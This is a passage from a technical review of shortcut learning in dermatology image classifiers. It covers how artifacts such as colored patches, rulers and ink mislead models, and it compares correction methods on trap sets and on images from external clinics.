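The features here are frozen only in the second stage, after the network has learned from the skewed data. In the test set, half of the 958 malignant and half of the 3,316 benign images had a patch. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

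| Test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant with a patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant without a patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign with a patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign without a patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| All | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Sensitivity rose a lot, but on images without patches, a drop in specificity offset most of the gain. The average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Half of the retraining images were malignant, compared with 12% of the original training images, so the new layer probably flags lesions as malignant more readily. Lowering the original network's threshold might have had a similar effect.

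There is reason to doubt the seemingly excellent result for malignant lesions with a patch. The original network detected these lesions as often as those without a patch, so the pasted patches apparently weren't causing it to miss cancers, unlike the patches in Nauta and colleagues' tests.

The retrained network also still responds to patches. It detected malignant lesions with a patch 13 percentage points more often than those without one, whereas the original network detected both about equally often. All the malignant images with patches, including the 60 in the retraining set, had the patches pasted in, while the benign images had real ones. The new layer could therefore have learned to treat signs of pasting as evidence of cancer. Pasting patches into benign images as well would test this.

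Le and colleagues also found evidence inside the network that the shortcut remained. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, which switched off many units that responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas. Some of the remaining units responded to both lesions and patches. One of them responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch instead in images that had one.

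A new last layer may be unable to correct for such a unit. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of a lesion signal and a patch signal. If two lesions have signals of 1 and 3, and each is next to a patch with a signal of 5, the unit outputs 5 for both, so no new weight can recover the difference between the lesions from this unit. If the unit added the signals instead, it would output 6 and 8, and the last layer could subtract the output of a second unit that recorded only the patch.

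### Filtering the training images with a vision-language model

Retraining on balanced data requires knowing which images have patches. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used a vision-language model to find them. They first trained it on 1,300 unlabeled nature photographs to give more specific descriptions. The model wrote 16 descriptions of each photograph. CLIP, a frozen network that measures how well a text matches an image, scored each description by how clearly it distinguished its photograph from the others. Training then favored the descriptions with higher scores.

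Applied to 29,967 ISIC images, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture", although nobody had told it about patches. Xiang and colleagues used these phrases as follows:

1. Represent each image by its CLIP similarity to every phrase in a fixed list, and train a linear probe on these scores.
2. Group similar phrases into clusters, and keep the ten clusters that best identify images from SONIC, the children's study that used the patches.
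3. Flag each training image whose highest score on these clusters exceeds a threshold.
4. Remove the 6,463 flagged images and retrain the probe.

Because of the second step, the filtering was not fully automatic. The model named the patches by itself, but the researchers used SONIC membership to decide which phrases described an artifact. A person reading the list could perhaps have picked the same phrases.

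The filter had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%. To test the correction, Xiang and colleagues took malignant test images that a probe had classified correctly and inserted a patch into each. The original probe then misclassified 74.9% of them, and the retrained probe 59.9%.

So with a patch added, the corrected probe still missed three in five of the cancers it would otherwise have found. If it detected 80 of 100 malignant lesions without patches, it would detect only 32 with them. The actual starting figure is unknown because the paper doesn't report sensitivity on unaltered ISIC images. The two error rates also cover somewhat different images, because each probe classified a different set of lesions correctly before patches were added.

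So much error probably remained for several reasons. If the precision and recall describe the removed images, about 1,200 images with patches, all benign, stayed in the training set. The retrained probe also used the same list of phrases, so its inputs still included each image's similarity to "orange circular marker". Deleting the patch phrases might help, but a patch could also change an image's similarity to other phrases. Even perfect filtering might not be enough, because patches still misled Nauta and colleagues' retrained network, which had trained on images with the patches painted over.

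### What do dermatology models record?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether probes on MONET or PanDerm, another large model for skin images, rely on rulers, ink or patches. To run one, researchers would only have to train a probe and repeat Nauta and colleagues' patch-insertion test on it.

Work with similar models suggests that the features do encode these marks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used a CLIP model trained on skin lesions to label the units of a separate VGG classifier. The method matched units to written descriptions and found one unit each for scale bars, blue band-aids and red skin. The CLIP model's own features almost certainly distinguish such marks, since it helped to label these units. In the VGG classifier, the band-aid and red-skin units contributed strongly to the "other" diagnosis, and the scale-bar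 unit contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

Researchers also use models like MONET to audit other classifiers. In a method called MA-MONET, the model scores how strongly each image shows various concepts, and researchers look for correlations between these scores and the classifier's output. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, point out that a classifier's output can correlate with a concept it does not use. Reimers and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing images with the same diagnosis.

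Janizek and colleagues tested this with artificial images of simple shapes. They trained models on data in which a feature was strongly negatively correlated with the label, then audited them on images in which the correlation was positive. An audit based on correlations identified the direction of the feature's effect in 18% of cases. Their own method, which measures how the output changes along concept activation vectors inside the model, did so in 92%. In earlier tests, it had failed for features based on an object's position, so it might also miss a cue such as a ruler usually being in one corner.

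### Removing a direction estimated from example images

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found and corrected a shortcut in a probe on WhyLesion-CLIP, a vision-language model for skin lesions. They trained the probe on the model's features for 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions from ISIC 2019. To see what the probe used, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list of features as a combination of a few components, ideally with one recognizable meaning each. Two of the most influential components responded to red or pink backgrounds.

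They then doubled the red channel in the test images. The probe's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The probe had evidently learned to associate redness with lesions other than melanoma. This change also reddens the lesion itself, where color can be medically relevant, so some of the effect may not come from a shortcut.

The correction resembles A-ClArC:

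1. Take images of lesions other than melanoma, and select those in which the red component is strong and those in which it is weak.
2. Subtract the average features of the second group from those of the first. The difference is the red direction u.
3. While training a new probe, add a random multiple of u, between −0.25 and 0.25, to each image's features.

If the probe's weights are w, adding cu to the features changes its score by c(w·u). The random shifts are unrelated to the diagnosis, so a probe with a large w·u makes avoidable errors in training. Training therefore pushes w·u towards zero, much as the RR-ClArC penalty does.

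With the new probe, doubling the red channel lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. This is a large improvement for very little computation, though Dreyer and colleagues tested only redness. Developers could try the same procedure with a patch or ruler direction, but they would still have to estimate that direction well.

### Removing a direction described in words

Vision-language models can also classify images without a trained probe. In this zero-shot approach, the image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers h, and the text encoder does the same for "This is a malignant lesion" and "This is a benign lesion", giving m and b. The model predicts the description whose list has the larger product with h. It calls a lesion malignant if

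h·(m − b) > 0

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, tried to correct this kind of classifier with a written description of the artifact. Their method, TIE, needs no example images to estimate the direction:

1. Encode the sentences "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch", and scale each result to length one.
2. Sort the images into those with and without a patch, using existing labels. A version called TIE* instead assigns each image to the sentence it matches better.
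3. For each group, compute λ, the average position of its images along the matching sentence's direction v.
4. Replace h with h − λv, and classify the image as before.

Unlike projection, TIE subtracts the same amount from every image in a group, which preserves the differences between them. Lu and colleagues show that, in a simple statistical model, projection gives better accuracy for the worst group only when the text direction matches the artifact almost perfectly.

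The table shows each method's average and worst-group accuracy on ISIC with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The images fall into three groups: benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant without one. The method that projects image features also strengthens directions that a language model suggests are useful, so its row does not show the effect of projection alone.

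| Correction | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 70.2% |
| Project the text features | 21.4% | 72.5% |
| Project the image features | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| TIE, with patch labels | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| TIE*, without patch labels | 61.1% | 71.7% |

TIE raised the accuracy of the worst group by 24 points and barely lowered average accuracy. However, the experiment had no group for malignant lesions with a patch, so it could not test whether a patch still makes the classifier miss a cancer.

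The formula also shows that TIE makes a smaller change than it may seem. After the correction, the model calls a lesion malignant if

h·(m − b) − λv·(m − b) > 0

The second term is the same for every image in a group, so TIE amounts to using separate thresholds for images with and without patches. It cannot change the ranking of lesions within either group, so the AUC on images without patches stays the same. On those images, TIE can only trade sensitivity against specificity. Separate thresholds could correct for a patch that shifts every score by a similar amount, but not for one that affects some lesions much more than others.

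TIE also depends on sorting the images correctly. Lu and colleagues found that most failures of TIE* occurred when it put an image in the wrong group and so shifted it in the wrong direction. The words may also fit the images poorly. Lu and colleagues suspect this is why, with one of three models on photographs of birds, TIE did worse than projecting the text features.

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses example images instead of moving h. Its method needs a small reference set for each group, meaning each combination of diagnosis and unwanted feature. If a test image matches a group's text description but lies far from that group's reference images, the method lowers the score for that description. On chest X-rays, accuracy for the worst group was 65.2%, compared with 52.2% for TIE and 44.8% without a correction.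 The paper includes no tests on skin images. To correct for patches in ISIC, developers would need reference images of malignant lesions with patches, which they would again have to make by pasting.

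## Do the corrections hold on images from other clinics?

Researchers have tested most of the corrections on held-out images from the same collection as the training data. Those images come from the same hospitals and cameras, so a correction can do well on them and still fail elsewhere. Researchers have also tested a few corrections on external test sets, with mixed results. Nobody appears to have tested projection, or an explanation penalty for patches, rulers or ink, on skin images from another clinic.

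### Why is another clinic a harder test?

A new clinic has different cameras, patients, rulers and pens, and a different share of melanomas. In the talk *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) traces the link between artifact and diagnosis to the hospital, whose procedures determine which artifacts appear in its images and whose patients determine which diagnoses it contributes. That link can be weaker or reversed in images from another hospital.

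In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported results for a ResNet-50 trained on Derm7pt, a labeled release of the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. Its AUC was 0.833 on test images from Derm7pt but 0.673 on ISIC 2020. Six networks trained on ISIC 2020 reached 0.870 to 0.913 on that dataset, so its images are not too hard to classify. But we can't tell from the drop how much of it came from artifacts, from differences in cameras and patients, or from Derm7pt's small size (about 1,000 lesions).

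Some measures change with the disease rate, even if the classifier works equally well at both clinics. The classifier in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of the lesions were melanomas. In ISIC 2020, only 584 of 33,126 images show melanomas. At that rate, the classifier's precision would fall from 47% to 13% and its F1 from 0.59 to 0.22. AUC does not depend on the disease rate, so it is a fairer measure for comparing clinics.

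An external test can also miss a shortcut completely. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, added a colored square to the edge of every training image from HAM10000. In each class, 52 to 80% of the images got that class's color, and the rest got the other class's color. When the same two colors were linked differently to the diagnosis in the test images, performance fell steadily as the link in the training data got stronger. When test images had no squares, or squares in new colors, performance hardly changed. The pattern was similar on images from Barcelona and on ordinary photographs from the Atlas.

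A network can rely on patches and still do well at a clinic that doesn't use them. The Atlas and Modena images contain no patches, and neither do the other external sets below that researchers checked for them. A good AUC on such images therefore doesn't show that a patch correction worked, and there is no particular reason to expect a successful correction to raise the AUC.

### Trap sets

A trap set splits one image collection so that the link between artifacts and diagnosis in the training images is reversed in the test images. Bissoto and colleagues introduced these splits for skin images in 2020, using their hand labels for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles (the gel is a fluid between the skin and the lens), rulers, ink and patches. For example, an optimization program puts most malignant images with dark corners into the training set and most benign images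 with dark corners into the test set.

Suppose rulers appear in 60% of the melanomas and 20% of the benign lesions used for training, and the rates are swapped in the test set. A classifier that uses only the presence of a ruler would have an AUC of 0.70 on the training images and 0.30 on the test images. An AUC below 0.5 therefore suggests that the artifacts are misleading the classifier.

In 2022, the same group extended the trap to ISIC 2019 and made its strength adjustable, from 0, where the split is random, to 1, where the program places every image. The table gives each artifact's correlation with melanoma.

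| Artifact | Random split, training | Strongest trap, training | Strongest trap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Ruler | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel border | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Colored patch | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The trap works for rulers and dark corners, but not for patches. Patches are associated with benign lesions in both the training and test sets, and more strongly in the test set, presumably because hardly any melanomas with patches were available. A network that relies on patches would therefore do better on the test set. We can learn little about patches or ink from good results on trap sets.

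### Adversarial unlearning

Bissoto and colleagues used trap sets to test Learning Not to Learn (LNTL), a form of adversarial unlearning. The network's early layers feed a diagnosis classifier and seven small artifact classifiers, one for each artifact. Training has two phases:

1. Train the early layers and the diagnosis classifier as usual.
2. Add the artifact classifiers and train each to detect its artifact. At the same time, adjust the early layers so that detection gets harder.

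The second phase works by reversing a gradient. The early layers follow

combined gradient = diagnosis gradient − 0.3 × artifact gradient

Suppose a small increase in one weight would lower the diagnosis error at a rate of 1 and an artifact classifier's error at a rate of 5. Ordinary training would raise the weight. Here the weight helps detect the artifact much more than it helps the diagnosis, so the combined gradient is −1 + 0.3 × 5 = 0.5 and training lowers the weight.

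The researchers trained classifiers on the trap training set and tested them on the matching test set and on the Atlas, which has both dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs. The table gives the AUCs.

| Network | Correction | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | Background erased | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
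| ResNet-18 | LNTL | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Background erased | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| ResNet-152 | LNTL | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

On the trap test, unlearning only improved ResNet-18 from worse than chance to about chance. More training data and larger artifact classifiers did not help. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for skin-lesion models.

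The external results are a little more encouraging. Unlearning raised ResNet-18's AUC on the Atlas by 0.038 for dermoscopic images and 0.024 for photographs, although the second gain is about as large as the variation between runs. The larger network's gain on photographs is harder to interpret because its untreated baseline has a different design. Erasing the background did best on the trap test and worst on the Atlas, so trap results can't replace an external test.

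### Unlearning one artifact at a time

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei argue in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that the seven artifact classifiers may have interfered with one another, since the 2020 study never tested them separately. They unlearned ink and rulers one at a time and compared LNTL with a second adversarial method, Turning a Blind Eye (TABE).

TABE alternates between two steps. It trains the artifact classifier to detect the artifact, then trains the rest of the network to make that classifier uncertain. The loss for the second step is lowest when the classifier gives every answer the same probability. For a classifier that gives a probability p that ink is present, it is

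confusion loss = −½ [log p + log(1 − p)]

The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 2.31 at p = 0.99. The researchers also tried a hybrid, CLGR, which combines this loss with LNTL's gradient reversal.

They trained an EfficientNet-B3 on ISIC images from 2017 and 2020. To create a shortcut as strong as the one in the commercial network that Winkler and colleagues tested, they removed benign images with ink and made many altered copies of the malignant ones. They did much the same for rulers. The test images were Winkler and colleagues' 130 lesions from Heidelberg, photographed with and without ink. For the ruler test, they pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs. These are the AUCs, averaged over six training runs:

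| Correction | Ink experiment: unmarked | Ink experiment: with ink | Ruler experiment: unmarked | Ruler experiment: with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

This is the best evidence so far that a correction can work at another clinic. The lesions are the same with and without the mark, so differences in patients or cameras can't explain the improvement. With rulers in the images, the uncorrected network ranked a nevus above a melanoma in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the network corrected with CLGR. Performance on unmarked images barely changed.

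But the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, and the lesions were unusually easy to classify. They also reported only AUC, which can hide an increase in false alarms if a ruler raises all scores equally.

#### Unlearning the camera

In a further experiment, they tried to remove information about the imaging instrument. ISIC doesn't always record the instrument, so they used image dimensions as a stand-in, with eight common sizes as the categories to unlearn. They tested on the Atlas, on 852 photographs from the Asan collection in South Korea, and on MClass, a benchmark with 100 dermoscopic images and 100 photographs. MClass's dermoscopic images come from the ISIC archive, so they are not an external test set. The table gives AUCs for ResNeXt-101.

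| Correction | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, photographs | Asan, photographs | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.744 |
| LNTL | 0.776 | 0.597 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.778 |
| TABE | 0.817 | 0.674 | 0.857 | 0.908 | 0.768 |
| CLGR | 0.784 | 0.650 | 0.785 | 0.818 | 0.807 |

TABE helped on photographs but not on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. Those dermoscopic images are the closest match to what happens when a new clinic sends the kind of image the network was trained on. The researchers focused on ResNeXt-101 because it had scored well on these same test sets, which may make the results look better than they should. Across all five network designs, TABE raised the AUC by an average of 0.07 on Asan and 0.04 on the Atlas photographs, but changed it by less than 0.01 on the Atlas's dermoscopic images, where it helped only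 two of the five.

They also tried unlearning ink or rulers together with the camera, but unlearning the camera alone was still the best setup overall. Removing a known artifact therefore added little on these external sets, even though it had worked well on the Heidelberg pairs.

### Training on groups of artifacts

Developers can also train a network to do well whether or not an artifact is present, instead of making the artifact undetectable. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) divided the ISIC 2019 training images into groups, called environments. Each group has one combination of the seven artifacts and one diagnosis, such as "melanoma with a ruler and dark corners". Of 256 possible groups, more than 90 contained images.

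They then trained with GroupDRO, which minimizes the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on 900 benign images without rulers and 2.0 on 100 with rulers, while another has a loss of 0.4 on both groups. Ordinary training favors the first network because its average loss is lower (0.29 versus 0.4), while GroupDRO favors the second because its worst group has a lower loss (0.4 versus 2.0). GroupDRO can't help a group that has no images, such as melanomas with patches.

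NoiseCrop, applied at test time, replaces everything outside the lesion with random colored noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. On the strongest trap set, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.58, GroupDRO 0.68, and GroupDRO with NoiseCrop 0.74. NoiseCrop alone raised the ordinary network's AUC above 0.72, so it accounts for most of the gain. The ordinary network must already have learned useful lesion features, which the artifacts overrode.

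The researchers also tested on four external sets: PH2, the two halves of the Atlas, and PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs. The full method helped consistently only on PAD-UFES-20 and did worse than ordinary training on the rest. GroupDRO without NoiseCrop helped on PH2, and on the Atlas photographs when the training set was strongly biased. On the Atlas's dermoscopic images, nothing beat ordinary training. The researchers count this as success on three of four sets, but the successful version varied, and a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results.

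Bissoto and colleagues attribute the pattern to the artifacts in each set. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, as ISIC does, while the Atlas has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. The networks may have learned to ignore the artifacts they had seen rather than rely on medical signs. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the four sets differ in many other ways. They also suspect that NoiseCrop hurt performance because it removed other shortcuts in the background, but it could equally have removed useful information about the patient's skin. In his 2024 talk, Bissoto concluded that robustness to artifacts had not made the networks more robust in general.

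#### Later versions

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *EPVT*, reported better external results with a vision transformer. They divided the ISIC 2019 training images into five groups: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers and none of these. The network learns a short list of numbers, called a prompt, for each group. A small additional network estimates which groups a new image resembles and blends their prompts accordingly. During training, the method also blends pairs of images from different groups. The table gives AUCs over five runs and includes, for comparison, an adversarial method that uses gradient reversal.

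| Training | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, photographs | PAD-UFES-20 | PH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.812 | 0.716 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| GroupDRO | 0.825 | 0.729 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.841 | 0.852 |
| EPVT | 0.837 | 0.740 | 0.867 | 0.919 |

EPVT beat ordinary training on all four sets. GroupDRO's gains were no larger than the variation between runs, and it did worse than ordinary training on PAD-UFES-20. EPVT's largest gain was on PH2, which has only 40 melanomas. It is also unclear how much of EPVT's improvement has to do with artifacts. Prompts alone raised the average AUC by only 0.001, and blending images can help a network for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Assigning training images to the five groups at random would have tested this.

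Results on trap sets also vary between studies. *Discover and Cure* (2023) used the 2020 splits and found an AUC of 0.364 for both ordinary training and GroupDRO, so it did not reproduce the 10-point gain from the 2022 study. Its own method finds visual concepts that the network links to one diagnosis, then blends pictures of those concepts into training images of the other. This raised the AUC to 0.551, which is only slightly better than guessing. Bissoto and colleagues believe GroupDRO worked in their study because their groups were very detailed, which may explain the difference.

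### Letting a person mark the artifact

A clinic's own staff could point out its artifacts. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, have a person mark points on the lesion and points on the artifact or background of each new image. The method scores every channel of the network's last feature layer:

score = α × (sum of its values at lesion points) − (1 − α) × (sum at artifact points)

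The method keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores and sets the others to zero. With α = 0.4, a channel with a value of 2 on the lesion and 0.5 on a ruler scores 0.5. A channel with a value of 1 on the lesion and 3 on the ruler scores −1.4, so the method would probably set it to zero.

On the strongest trap set, this raised the AUC from 0.584 to 0.750 with 20 points on the lesion and 20 on artifacts. With one point of each, the AUC was 0.722, about the same as with NoiseCrop, which needs a full outline of the lesion.

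The method seems well suited to a new clinic because it needs no retraining and the ruler doesn't have to look like the ones in ISIC, but the researchers tested it only on ISIC 2019. If a channel responds to both lesion and ruler, the method must either keep the ruler's influence or lose information about the lesion. In their slides, Bissoto and colleagues also say they don't know how to handle cues spread over the whole image, such as the effect of a different camera.

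### Projection and explanation penalties

In the ISIC 2019 experiments with projection and explanation penalties, the poisoned test sets changed the artifact but not the clinic.

The closest exception is the "dark skin" experiment by Yan and colleagues, which used a separate test collection, Diverse Dermatology Images. Replacing the last layer raised the overall AUC there from 0.634 to 0.637 without the concept penalty and to 0.646 with it. But this experiment tested skin tone rather than an artifact, and their experiments with rulers, dark corners and other artifacts used only ISIC images.

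### Why might an artifact direction fail at another clinic?

An artifact direction describes how the artifacts at one clinic change a network's activations, and another clinic's artifacts may change them differently. Suppose a network computes

melanoma score = a1 + a2

and a ruler at clinic A adds (3, 0) to the activations. Developers estimate the direction as (1, 0) and project it out, which removes the ruler's effect completely. At clinic B, the rulers are white instead of black and add (1.8, 2.4). They raise the score by 4.2 before the correction and still raise it by 2.4 afterwards, so 57% of the effect remains. Nothing in clinic A's test images would have revealed this.

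Rulers do differ this much in practice. In Winkler and colleagues' test, only four of the six scale bars caused many false alarms. Bissoto and colleagues trained networks to detect artifacts in ISIC images and then tested them on the Atlas. The AUC fell from 0.982 to 0.703 for rulers and from 0.978 to 0.757 for ink, but only from 0.956 to 0.860 for dark corners, which look more alike everywhere. These detectors were whole networks rather than single directions, but a direction estimated from the same ISIC images could easily have the same problem.

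The new clinic's camera can also interfere with the correction. R-ClArC uses a detector to decide when to project. If a camera with a warmer light shifts the activations of all images, the detector may fire on clean images or miss real artifacts. Firing on clean images would be close to projecting on every image, which did severe damage in Bareeva and colleagues' networks. The correction could also do more harm at a clinic whose patients have more lesions with white, scar-like areas, because projecting out a direction for bright reflections would remove useful information from more of its images.

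### A leave-one-clinic-out test

Developers could check for these problems by leaving out one clinic at a time. Researchers already use such splits for other medical images. In one collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, for example, four are for training and one is for testing. ISIC 2019 would allow three rounds, with Vienna, Barcelona and New York each left out once. A round would go as follows:

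1. Train the network on the other two clinics. Use only their images to estimate the artifact direction, pick the layer and set the threshold for flagging a lesion.
2. Take melanomas and benign lesions without artifacts from the left-out clinic, and add that clinic's own rulers or ink to copies of them.
3. Run both versions of each image through the network, with and without the correction. Record sensitivity, specificity, AUC and the change in score that the artifact causes.
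4. Estimate a second direction from other images at the left-out clinic, and repeat step 3 with it.

The last step separates two kinds of failure. Suppose a ruler raises the melanoma score by 2 points before the correction. If the ruler still adds 1.5 points with the imported direction but only 0.3 with the local one, the direction did not transfer. If it adds 1.5 points with both, projection doesn't work well on that clinic's rulers. The same design works for explanation penalties, except that step 4 would require retraining with masks from the left-out clinic.

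The pairs isolate the effect of the artifact, and the images without artifacts show how much the correction reduces performance at the new clinic. Vienna's 1,113 melanoma images would also give a much more precise result than earlier paired tests. At a sensitivity of about 80%, the margin of error would be roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 16 for the 23 melanomas from Heidelberg.

Sensitivity should be reported separately because the same mark can cause different errors in different networks. Ink caused false alarms in Winkler and colleagues' study. But Bissoto cites an analysis of the 2019 ISIC competition in which average sensitivity was 70% for all melanomas and 53% for melanomas with pen marks. In the training data, ink was more common on basal cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses, so the networks may have mistaken inked melanomas for those. The analysis did not compare the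 same lesions with and without ink, and doctors may have drawn on the more difficult lesions.

Any test of the patch corrections would depend entirely on added patches, since no clinic has supplied images of melanomas with patches. A clinic could avoid the traces left by digital pasting by photographing each lesion twice, once with a real sticker beside it and once without.
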